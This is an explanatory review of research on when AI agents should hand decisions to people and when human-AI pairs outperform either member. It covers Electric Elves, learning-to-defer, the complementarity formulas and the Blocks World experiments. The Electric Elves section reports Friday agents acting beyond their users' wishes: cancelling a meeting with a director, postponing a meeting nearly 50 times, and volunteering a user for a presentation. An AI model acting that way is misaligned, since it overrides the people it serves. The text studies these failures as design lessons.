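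Scerri and colleagues list simpler triggers that other researchers proposed: an agent should hand over a decision when uncertainty is high, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the agent lacks the ability to decide. Each trigger covers only part of the inequality. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure will ask about trivial matters, and one that asks whenever harm is possible will ask even if the person knows no more than it does. But these triggers need fewer numbers, which is an advantage when the numbers are hard to estimate.

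### Why a single handover fails in a team

If the user didn't answer LookOut, its animated character waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and the user lost very little. In a team, an unanswered question can matter more because other people may be waiting for the answer.

Scerri and colleagues learned this from their Friday agents, which they ran at the University of Southern California in a system called Electric Elves. In the first design, Friday learned rules from its user's past choices. One set predicted what the user would do about a meeting, such as postponing it by five minutes, and another predicted whether the user would want Friday to ask first.

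Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, describe a two-week trial of this design with five people and give results for two of them. One user's Friday made no more errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user tended to choose a different remedy each time, so Friday's predictions kept being wrong and the user gave it no autonomy. The trial shows how much this method depends on a consistent user, but 20 decisions from one user and ten from the other are too few to show how common either pattern is.

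A worse problem appeared when Friday had learned to ask. It would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself, and then ran the system around the clock. It failed in several ways:

- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
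- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The time limit returned control to Friday whether or not Friday was competent to decide. The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday correctly applied a learned rule each time, but the rule did not account for the other participants or the earlier delays.

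### Strategies with several steps

Scerri and colleagues responded in 2002 with a model in which an agent plans a sequence of handovers. A problem in this model has six parts: an agent, a joint activity, the agent's role in it, the constraints that tie this role to other people's roles, a decision the role requires, and the set of people and agents who could make that decision. For a meeting, Friday's role is to make sure its user arrives on time, and the constraint is that everybody arrives together. The decision is whether the user will attend at the scheduled time, and either the user or Friday can make it. Friday must choose the actions with the highest expected value for the whole team.

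Let A mean that the agent decides, H that the person decides, and D that the agent delays or rearranges the joint work. A strategy is a sequence of these letters, which the agent follows until somebody decides. In H(5)A, the person has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if the person hasn't. In ADH, the agent tries first, delays or rearranges the work if it can't decide soon enough, and then turns to the person. A one-shot rule allows only A or H.

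To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer at each moment, what waiting costs the team, and what a delay costs and gains. Let P(t) be the probability density of an answer at time t, and let W(t) be the cost to the team of having no decision until then. If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the strategy HA has the expected utility

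EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q(H) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) · [Q(A) − W(T)].

The integral covers every case in which the person answers in time, less the cost of the waiting. The remaining term covers silence, after which the team gets the agent's decision and has paid for the whole wait. (In the full model, the quality of each decision can also change with time.)

A delay has a fixed price and sets the waiting clock back. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes of indecision cost only as much as they would have a quarter of an hour before the meeting. For a delay of length L made at time s, the total charge by a later time t is

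W(s) + [W(t − L) − W(s − L)] + the price of the delay.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent's decision is worth 60 and the person's 100. Missing the deadline scores −100, and the person answers in time with probability 0.5. Neither waiting before the deadline nor interrupting the person lowers the score.

| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| H | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 |
| HA | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 |
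| HDHA, with a delay costing 5 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (80 − 5) = 87.5 |

A one-shot agent that allows for the possibility that people won't answer chooses A and gets 20 points fewer than it would with HA. One that assumes people always answer does much worse, because it chooses H expecting 100 points and gets 0 on average.

The delay in HDHA is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected value by less than 20. If the person doesn't answer the first request, the agent can decide at once, for an expected value of 60, or delay and ask again, for 80 minus the loss from the delay.

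This assumes that the person is as likely to answer the second request as the first. That may be optimistic, because silence is some evidence that the person is in a lecture or has lost the phone. If the chance of an answer to the second request is q, delaying with a penalty of 5 is worth 55 + 40q, which is better than deciding immediately only if q is above 1/8.

The ranking also depends on how disruptive requests are. If each request reduces a strategy's value by c, then HA is worth 80 − c, and HDHA is worth 87.5 − 1.5c because the agent makes the second request half the time. HDHA is best when c is below 15, HA is best when c is between 15 and 20, and the agent should decide without asking when c is above 20.

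Scerri and colleagues show more generally that an agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. So if losses from waiting don't accelerate and the person is equally likely to answer at every moment, an agent that was right to ask should wait forever, because its prospects never get worse. They also show that a delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high, and that no fixed number of delays is best in every setting.

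They also generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of these, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the best decision maker and wait. When the harm from waiting grew fast, the agent gave that decision maker a brief chance to decide and then took the decision back. Strategies with more transfers were mainly useful between these extremes.

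### From strategies to a working agent

Friday couldn't follow one fixed strategy, because its user's chance of answering changed as the user moved around. On average, users took five minutes to answer a message on their office computer and an hour on a handheld device. Scerri and colleagues therefore turned the model into a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning under uncertainty. The designer specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm then computes a policy, which gives the best action in every state.

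Each state for a meeting included who controlled the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was and how much time was left. Dividing time finely produced about 2,800 states. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. The rewards reflected the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, and the penalties reflected late arrivals, postponements and messages to the user. The penalty for a fourth postponement was so high that Friday would never choose it. Under one policy, Friday asked its user, waited, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

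Friday could now avoid the earlier mistakes by calculating which action scored best. One long delay scored better than dozens of short ones. Wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a large penalty, so it was worth asking the user first. When Friday was likely to decide badly, it could postpone the meeting to give its user more time to answer.

The group also used Friday agents to choose presenters for its research meetings, by collecting bids from the users' agents and deciding when to close the auction. This problem was much the same every time, and Scerri and colleagues found that they could replace the decision process with three lines of code that followed HA. In three auctions, the simple version would have closed the bidding with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the full version. The full version is therefore worth using mainly where circumstances vary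 between decisions.

### Electric Elves in use

Ten members of the research group used the redesigned system heavily between June and December 2000. Their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings postponed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes themselves. The system ran seven auctions for presentations. It chose the presenter in five, and a person stepped in twice because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

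According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the catastrophic mistakes of the first design. Most of the remaining errors were minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings. They ordered lunch through their agents so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop talked about marketing to computers.

The system also had drawbacks. Friday posted its user's location on a web page, which some users felt as a loss of privacy, and it needed credit card details to order lunch. Although the system was meant to fit meetings around people, some people began to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later returned to the project's lessons about privacy, adjustable autonomy and social norms in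 offices.

The deployment is good evidence that an agent can manage handovers for months without driving its users away, but weaker evidence that the model's decisions were good. The 2002 paper's three authors were all users, there was no comparison group, and the counts of postponed meetings don't show how many postponements were right. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions were reasonable but not always optimal, and that users' feedback was too subjective to settle how good they were.

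Users also wanted a direct say in when Friday could act. Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions or situations. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who always answered when in the office could forbid Friday to decide alone while they were there. These constraints took priority over expected value, so Friday couldn't break a prohibition even for a large expected gain.

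A prohibition can also rule out earlier actions. If every action in a state is forbidden, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any action that might lead to it. Scerri and colleagues combined all ten of the users' constraints and found that they eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states. Friday still had many choices, and no single user had supplied all ten constraints, so the constraints supplemented the calculation without replacing it.

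### Where the numbers come from

Someone has to supply the numbers for each of these calculations. Horvitz gave LookOut default values for each outcome, but users could change them or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. LookOut's probabilities came from a text classifier that he trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar, and the program kept learning from its user's behaviour.

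For Friday, the designers estimated response times and set the costs by hand. They assumed that the user's decision was sometimes about as good as Friday's and sometimes ten times better. They also assumed that a user who answered was always right, so a user who promised to arrive in 15 minutes would do so.

The worked example shows how one wrong value can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose the agent values its own decision at 60, but the decision is really worth −100 because it would mistakenly cancel an important meeting. After the first silence, the agent will refuse any delay with a penalty above 20, although a delay with a penalty of nearly 100 would still be worthwhile. In effect, this happened when the five-minute limit expired and Friday cancelled the weekly research meeting.

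Scerri and colleagues varied Friday's settings and recomputed its policy to see how far its behaviour depended on them. One setting was the penalty for changing the team's arrangements, for example by postponing a meeting. Friday would ask its user in the most states when this penalty was moderate, and in fewer when it was lower or higher. The researchers had expected Friday's autonomy to change in only one direction as the penalty rose. When the penalty is small, a wrong change does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very large, Friday clearly shouldn't make a change. The user's opinion is worth most in between, where the right choice is less certain.

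This finding comes from computed policies, not from observing Friday in the office, and it counts states without weighting them by how often Friday would be in them. But it contradicts the natural assumption that an agent should always ask more as the stakes rise. A similar peak appeared when the researchers varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. When that penalty was high, Friday acted alone because it could no longer risk a slow answer, even though its own decision was likely to be poor.

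Small changes to most of the values that Friday used made little difference to its policy. With other values, the policy could change abruptly, especially in response to the value placed on holding a meeting without the user. A designer who applies the model to another task therefore can't assume that rough estimates will be accurate enough.

The model also covers only one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues point out that a person who receives many requests at once will answer each more slowly. If ten agents ask the same user at once, each could apply the model correctly and still overestimate the chance of a reply, because the model leaves out the other nine requests.

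### Rules in place of expected values

People in organisations usually follow rules about which decisions are theirs, rather than working out the expected value of consulting their manager. In *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) applies this idea to mixed teams of people and software agents. She defines autonomy as the freedom to select a course of action and uses norms to vary that freedom with the circumstances.

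A norm in her system is an obligation or prohibition that applies in specified conditions, with a numerical priority and a sanction for breaking it. For example, a disaster team might oblige a drone to photograph a district by noon but prohibit it from flying near responders, and give the prohibition higher priority. The drone can choose its own route until a responder comes close, and then it has fewer options. Nobody has to transfer control at that moment, because the norm already specifies how the drone's freedom changes.

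Norms can also apply to a whole group. The group then divides its obligation into obligations for individuals or smaller groups, and fulfils the original by fulfilling these.

Dybalova tested the framework in two studies with Colored Trails, a computer game used to study how people and agents interact. The teams included both people and software agents, and either a person or an agent could coordinate them. She concluded that norms can coordinate such teams and support flexible autonomy. This shows the approach is workable but leaves open whether norms produce better handovers than a calculation of expected value.

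People can read and argue about a norm far more easily than a table of 2,800 states, but somebody must foresee the situations in which the norm should apply. Norms still involve numbers, because Dybalova's agents consider sanctions when deciding whether to obey. A sanction that is too light may fail to deter an agent, and one that is too heavy may keep it from making a sensible exception. Friday's safety constraints were stricter, since it could not choose to break one and accept the penalty.

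### Training language models to ask

A language-model agent can ask a person a question in ordinary words at any point. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested whether such agents follow Horvitz's kind of reasoning when their instructions simply state the cost of a question. After a robot had failed, six models had to choose between acting and asking a person for help, at stated costs from 1 to 10. Given the models' accuracy when they had to answer unaided, they should have asked up to a cost of about 5.3 and acted above it.

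None of the six models changed how often it asked when the cost of asking changed. Qwen asked in every episode, and at a cost of 10 it scored 4.6 to 6.3 points below the reference policy. Cosmos asked in 11% to 89% of episodes depending on how the researchers worded the instructions, but the cost made no difference. Including the correct decision rule in the instructions did not help. Cosmos asked least with that wording, because the rule required an estimate of its confidence and it always gave 100, which made the estimate meaningless.

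Researchers have begun to train models for this choice directly. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes an assistant that receives the costs as part of its input and learns to choose the actions with the highest reward under those costs. Some versions first write out an estimate of the reward for each possible action, much as LookOut compared its options. In each round of training, the assistant produces many attempts and learns from the successful ones. But an attempt can succeed through a lucky guess about what an ambiguous request means, so the researchers look for the sequence of actions that does best on average over many attempts and possible meanings, and train the assistant on examples of that sequence.

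*PACT* (2026) limits how many questions a robot can ask each day instead of assigning a penalty to each one. The robot assists a person over many days, and a classifier decides whether it should ask, using the robot's guesses about what the person wants, the person's profile, the history of their interactions, the time and the number of questions left. The classifier's training label is "don't ask" if the robot's current guesses were good enough to act on, and "ask" if they weren't. A daily limit is easier to set than a penalty, but these labels record only whether the robot needed help, not how much a mistake would matter to the person.

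In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), the researchers argue that models which fail to ask usually have the means to do so but don't notice an ambiguity or don't act on it. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and gave feedback on every question a model put to a person. A further condition kept the model from doing well by never asking. Models that became better at asking also completed more tasks. A model trained only on database queries asked better questions in software engineering as well, and the reverse was also true. The researchers take this as evidence that knowing when to ask is a general skill. It is encouraging evidence, but both kinds of task are programming, so it says little about a robot or an office calendar. (A related family of methods learns to choose between a person's answer and an AI's, case by case.)

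Asking at the right time only helps if the agent can use the reply. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* found that asking was worth much less when the person didn't answer in the robot's own vocabulary, by an amount that depended on the model. Even at costs where asking was the right choice, Qwen did slightly worse than the reference policy because it chose badly after unhelpful or wrong answers. Scerri and colleagues could ignore this problem because Friday's users picked from a list of options in a dialogue box. For an agent that asks open questions, Q(H) has to measure the value of what the agent does after hearing the answer, which may be much lower than the value of the decision the person had in mind.

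## Models of when a pair can beat its better member

Even when an agent follows a sensible rule for asking, the pair can do worse than its better member would alone. A pair achieves synergy only if it gets right some cases that its better member gets wrong. That depends on how the two members' mistakes overlap and on what happens when they disagree.

### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no questions. Let c be the share of cases that both get right, a the share that only the AI gets right, and b the share that only the person gets right. If their answers agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. Let q be the chance that the pair then settles on the right one. The scores are:

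AI alone = c + a

Person alone = c + b

Pair = c + q(a + b)

The pair therefore beats its better member only if q(a + b) is larger than both a and b, which means that

q > max(a, b) / (a + b).

The right-hand side is the share of disagreements that a pair would settle correctly by always siding with its better member. Even a pair that settles every disagreement correctly can't score above c + a + b, because it keeps the wrong answers that both members agree on.

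In both of the following examples, the AI is right on 85 of 100 cases and the person on 80.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 79 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 6 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 1 |
| Neither right | 5 | 14 |
| Ceiling | 95 | 86 |
| q must exceed | 15/25 = 60% | 6/7, or about 86% |
| Pair's score if q is 80% | 90 | 84.6 |

If both pairs settle disagreements with the same skill, the first gains five cases over the AI alone and the second loses slightly. If the first pair tossed a coin over each disagreement, it would average 82.5, better than the person but worse than the AI. That would be augmentation without synergy, as in the experiment on fake hotel reviews.

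Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove that the same threshold applies to rules that combine two answers with two levels of confidence. They also give an approximate limit on how strongly the parties' errors may correlate. In the examples, the correlation is about 0.14 for the first pair and 0.77 for the second. But the formula for the limit holds only for members who do little better than chance. At accuracies of 85% and 80%, it gives a limit of about 3, which excludes nothing because no correlation can exceed 1, so the counts are a safer guide.

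### Giving the person the last word

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to let the person decide after seeing the AI's answer. Let s be the chance that the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and k the chance that the person keeps their own answer when only they are right. Then q = (sa + kb) / (a + b), and a pair whose AI is the better member beats it only if

kb > (1 − s)a.

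The left side counts the AI mistakes the person corrects, and the right side counts the correct AI answers the person rejects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures of both habits, which Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. If k is 70%, s must exceed 53% in the first pair and 88% in the second.

How often a person follows the AI doesn't determine the pair's score. An ideal decision-maker in the first pair would side with the AI in the 15 disagreements where it is right, or 60% of the 25. Someone who sided with it in a random 60% of the 25 would settle only 13 correctly on average, and the pair would score 83.

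Guo, Wu and colleagues (a different Guo and Wu) use this distinction to analyse experiments in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). Their baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the better party. Their benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer more likely to be right. The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is the most anyone can expect to gain by choosing between the two answers. R is usually below the ceiling, because the available information may not reveal who is right.

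Let B be the score that people actually achieve, and Rₘ the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as they do. The shortfall then has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

People incur the first by following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second by following it on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this to older experiments. In one, Lai and Tan had asked people to detect deceptive hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so consistently better than the people that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so no style of explanation could have produced much synergy. In another, Bansal and colleagues had used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The pairs achieved synergy, but only a small part of what was possible. Bansal and colleagues suspected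 that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that reliance loss was minor and that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust the AI less would have helped them little.

People may also misread agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates the effect of AI advice into the new information it adds and the distortion in how a person uses it. One distortion is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. Agreement with the AI should reassure the person in the second pair less, because 14 of that pair's 93 agreed answers are wrong, compared with 5 of 75 in the first pair.

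People might learn when to give way in a disagreement if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that gave such feedback, especially alongside explanations. However, none of those studies varied the feedback experimentally.

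### Learning to defer

A person with the last word has to look at every case. Alternatively, a learned rule can send each case either to the AI or to the person, before the person has seen it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this approach learning to defer. Their system learns to minimise

Σᵢ [(1 − rᵢ) · (AI's loss on case i) + rᵢ · (person's loss on case i)],

where loss is a penalty for a poor prediction and rᵢ is 1 if the system defers case i to the person and 0 if it doesn't.

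An older method, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty whenever the AI passes a case to a person, which implicitly assumes that the person is equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of an AI that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

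Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when every error counts equally. The system should defer case x if

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | x).

This is the same comparison Horvitz makes between asking and acting, except that the system learns how skilled the person is from examples of their past decisions. Designers can add a penalty for consulting the person here too.

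Mozannar and Sontag show why training the AI first, then estimating both probabilities and comparing them, can fail if the AI is too simple to learn everything. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. An AI trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably does badly on each, whereas an AI trained together with the deferral rule can be fitted mainly to the smaller group. This second AI may score lower by itself but form a better pair with the expert, because it is right where the expert is wrong.

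A computer can't easily minimise a count of errors directly, because small changes to the AI usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more label that the AI can choose, and minimise

−log p(correct label) − [1 if the person is right, otherwise 0] · log p(defer).

They proved that the minimum of this smoother quantity gives the best rule, provided that the AI is flexible enough to represent it.

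The early demonstrations provide little evidence about working with real people. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were biased, inconsistent or better informed than the AI, and Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiments also used synthetic experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites more recent work on some of the practical obstacles, with methods for experts who vary over time, for missing records of what the expert would have decided, and for controlling how much work each party receives.

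### Combining the judgments statistically

A formula can also merge both judgments into a single answer, with more weight for the party that is more reliable or more confident. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, each party gives every possible label a noisy score. Let u_H and u_M be the strength of the person's and the machine's scores, meaning how far the right label stands out from the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the two parties' noise. In an idealised version of the model, the combined strength r satisfies

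r² = (u_H² + u_M² − 2ρu_H u_M) / (1 − ρ²),

and the pair's accuracy with L possible labels is

∫ Φ(x)ᴸ⁻¹ φ(x − r) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ its cumulative form. Accuracy rises with r. Rearranging the first formula shows what the person adds to the machine:

r² = u_M² + (u_H − ρu_M)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is never negative, so an ideal combination never does worse than the machine alone. The term is zero only if u_H = ρu_M. For example, a person half as strong as the machine adds nothing if their noise correlates at 0.5, but adds something if it correlates at 0.2.

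Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 distorted pictures, which 145 people and several image-recognition networks had sorted into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. They asked whether a mixed pair did better than both two people and two networks, which is a different test from synergy. It did so only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the network fell within a fairly narrow range. The result is useful to someone choosing a second reader, but the networks, such as AlexNet, are long out of date.

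Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the Bayesian model with a simpler formula. For a choice between two options, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M)).

Each x is a party's confidence, with a plus sign if that party chose the first option and a minus sign if it chose the second. The method learns the weights β from past cases. Suppose β₀ is 0, β_H is 1 and β_M is 2. If a person with confidence 0.9 disagrees with an AI with confidence 0.3, the person's option gets a probability of 57%.

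The researchers tested this on a task in which neuroscientists and language models had to tell a real study abstract from one with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, yet adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, teams with a person no longer consistently did better. This is good evidence that a weaker member can help, but the conditions were favourable. The models came from the Llama 2 family, already old by 2025, and the researchers chose models and test cases to keep the gap in accuracy between people and models small.

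### When no combining rule can help

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that the pair's average loss on each type lies somewhere between the person's and the AI's. Under this assumption, synergy is impossible in any of these situations:

- the person's loss and the AI's loss are each the same for every type;
- one party does at least as well as the other on every type;
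- the pair always gives the person the same weight, whatever the type.

If the AI is better on average, the exact condition for synergy is

(H − A) · E[w] < Cov(w, d).

H and A are the average losses of the person and the AI, and w is the weight on the person's judgment for a given type. The quantity d is the AI's loss on that type relative to its own average, minus the same figure for the person. To beat the AI alone, the pair must give the person's judgment more weight on types where the AI is unusually weak, by enough to make up for the person's higher average loss.

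In their worked example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease with an AI's help, and there are two equally common types of patient.

| | Doctor's loss | AI's loss | Weight on doctor | Pair's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The left side of the condition is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, equals the pair's gain over the AI. If the doctor's losses were 1.00 and 0.50 and the AI's were 0.35 and 0.65, the averages would be the same, but the same weights would give the pair a loss of about 0.53, which is worse than the AI alone.

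However, the loss for the second type of patient rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that a pair with synergy can never reduce the loss for every type compared with the person alone. If the person is already the better member on some type, the pair could improve on that type only by beating both members, which their assumption rules out. If the types correspond to race or sex, better average performance could leave one group worse off.

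*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves a related limit for probabilities. A compromise between two estimates can't beat the better one on any single case, though it may still beat both parties on average. Suppose the person thinks "yes" is 60% likely and the AI thinks it is 80% likely. Any compromise is worse than the AI's estimate if the answer is yes, and worse than the person's if it is no. A rule for combining estimates can avoid this limit by giving a probability higher or lower than both. For example, if two parties with independent evidence each think "yes" is 80% likely, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the combined probability of "yes" should be about 94%.

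Steyvers and colleagues' formula assumes that somebody knows how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely gain without knowing this, as with a new model or an unfamiliar kind of question. They look for an adjustment towards the AI's forecast that reduces the average squared error for every level of AI quality that the person considers plausible. In their basic model, one exists only if

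γ < δ · N.

Here γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2 for a person with an N of 40%, and below 0.05 for a more precise person with an N of 10%.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predicting the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried several prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when they told the model to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments. In that case, the combined forecast reduced the squared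 error from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

These tests measure augmentation, since the baseline is the person's forecasts alone, after a statistical correction. Part of the correlation may also come from unforeseeable events, which make both forecasts wrong in the same direction. Still, the results give little reason to expect a general-purpose language model to be right where people are wrong.

### What changes as the AI gets stronger

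Suppose an AI improves without losing any of the answers it already had right. Where it now correctly answers cases that only the person used to get right, b shrinks. Where it correctly answers cases that neither got right, a grows. If the AI is already the better member, both changes raise the q that the pair needs to beat it.

The next table shows this for a person who is right on 80% of cases, assuming that the two parties' errors are independent.

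| AI alone | Only AI right (a) | Only person right (b) | Ceiling | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 96% | 50% |
| 85% | 17% | 12% | 97% | 59% |
| 90% | 18% | 8% | 98% | 69% |
| 95% | 19% | 4% | 99% | 83% |
| 99% | 19.8% | 0.8% | 99.8% | 96% |

In the last row, the person and the AI disagree on 206 of 1,000 cases, and the person is right in only 8 of them. If the person recognises 6 of those 8, they can wrongly overrule the AI in at most 5 of the other 198 for the pair to still beat the AI alone. More than half of the person's interventions must be right at every level of AI accuracy, but with a strong AI the person is right in a much smaller share of disagreements and so has to be far more selective.

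A pair can beat its better member more easily if the AI's remaining mistakes are obvious to people. Steyvers and colleagues found some pictures that all six human judges labelled correctly and with high confidence, although at most one of the five networks did. A person could safely overrule an AI on cases like these even if they were rare. If the remaining mistakes look just like the AI's correct answers, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that there are then few reasons to involve a person, apart from ethical and legal ones.

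### What the condition leaves out

Information that only the person has makes b larger, but the counts don't show which arrangement can use it. For example, a doctor may have learned something important by talking to the patient. A deferral rule based only on the scan can pick out the kinds of scans that doctors tend to read well, but it can't take into account what this patient said. A doctor who makes the final decision can, which is an argument for leaving that decision to the doctor even when a learned rule would score better on the recorded data.

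The condition also treats every error as equally bad. In the second pair, the one case that only the person gets right might be a cancer, and the six that only the AI gets right might be healthy patients whom the person would have sent for another test. If missing the cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, the person is the better member. Designers can build such weights into the loss, but somebody has to choose them, and errors can't be counted when people don't agree on the right answer. Counting errors also doesn't determine who should be accountable. A hospital might require a doctor to sign every diagnosis because patients are entitled to an answer from someone responsible, even if the signature doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

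The person's time is easier to include. If the first pair settles 80% of its disagreements correctly, it gets five more cases right per hundred than the AI alone. At three minutes a case, a person who reviews all hundred spends an hour for each additional correct decision. A deferral rule that reached the same accuracy by sending the person 25 cases would need only 15 minutes for each. (Delay while others wait is a further cost, which Scerri and colleagues' handover model includes.)

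Finally, real collaborators can talk, notice a mistake they both made and arrive at a third answer, rather than just choose between their original two. Guo, Wu and Yiu explicitly exclude this possibility from their limits. Collaborators also change how they work over time. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a developer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly at first, checks them more carefully after some errors, and relaxes again when the assistant proves reliable. They propose judging the pair over the whole interaction, because a suggestion that the developer likes now may encourage too much reliance later. In that case q can change over time, and a measurement from the first week may not hold in the tenth.

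## Experiments that vary how much the agent decides

An experimenter can give the same task to many people and vary only how many of the decisions the agent makes. If the argument about interdependence is right, giving the agent more decisions should at some point stop improving the team's performance, even when the agent never makes a mistake.

### Blocks World for Teams

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each move a figure around nine rooms, look for coloured blocks and carry them to a drop zone in a fixed order. The players can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room. The agent worked efficiently, remembered every room it had visited and made no errors. The researchers made it this reliable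 so that a poor result couldn't come from people trusting a faulty machine.

Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played one game at each of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the person could order | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing, but it needed fewer orders |
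| 3 | Finding a colour or delivering it | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Everything, including which block to fetch |

At each level the new commands replaced the old ones, so a person at level 3 could no longer send the agent to a particular room. The agent reported when it had finished a task, but not where it was, what it had seen or what it would do next.

Participants ranked the autonomy levels by how demanding the agent was to work with, and this burden fell as autonomy rose. They also gave fewer commands. But the agent became more opaque, meaning that participants found it harder to follow what it was doing and to anticipate what it would do. The test statistic was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, both well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level.

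The results for speed were much weaker. Teams finished fastest on average below full autonomy, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from one game to the next, whereas a typical coordination error, such as both players fetching the same colour, added about 30 seconds.

Johnson and colleagues add that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of participants (20 of 24). This is weak support for the prediction, because if the four levels were equally fast, another level would still come first for 75% of participants (18 of 24) on average. A result at least this favourable to the prediction would then occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

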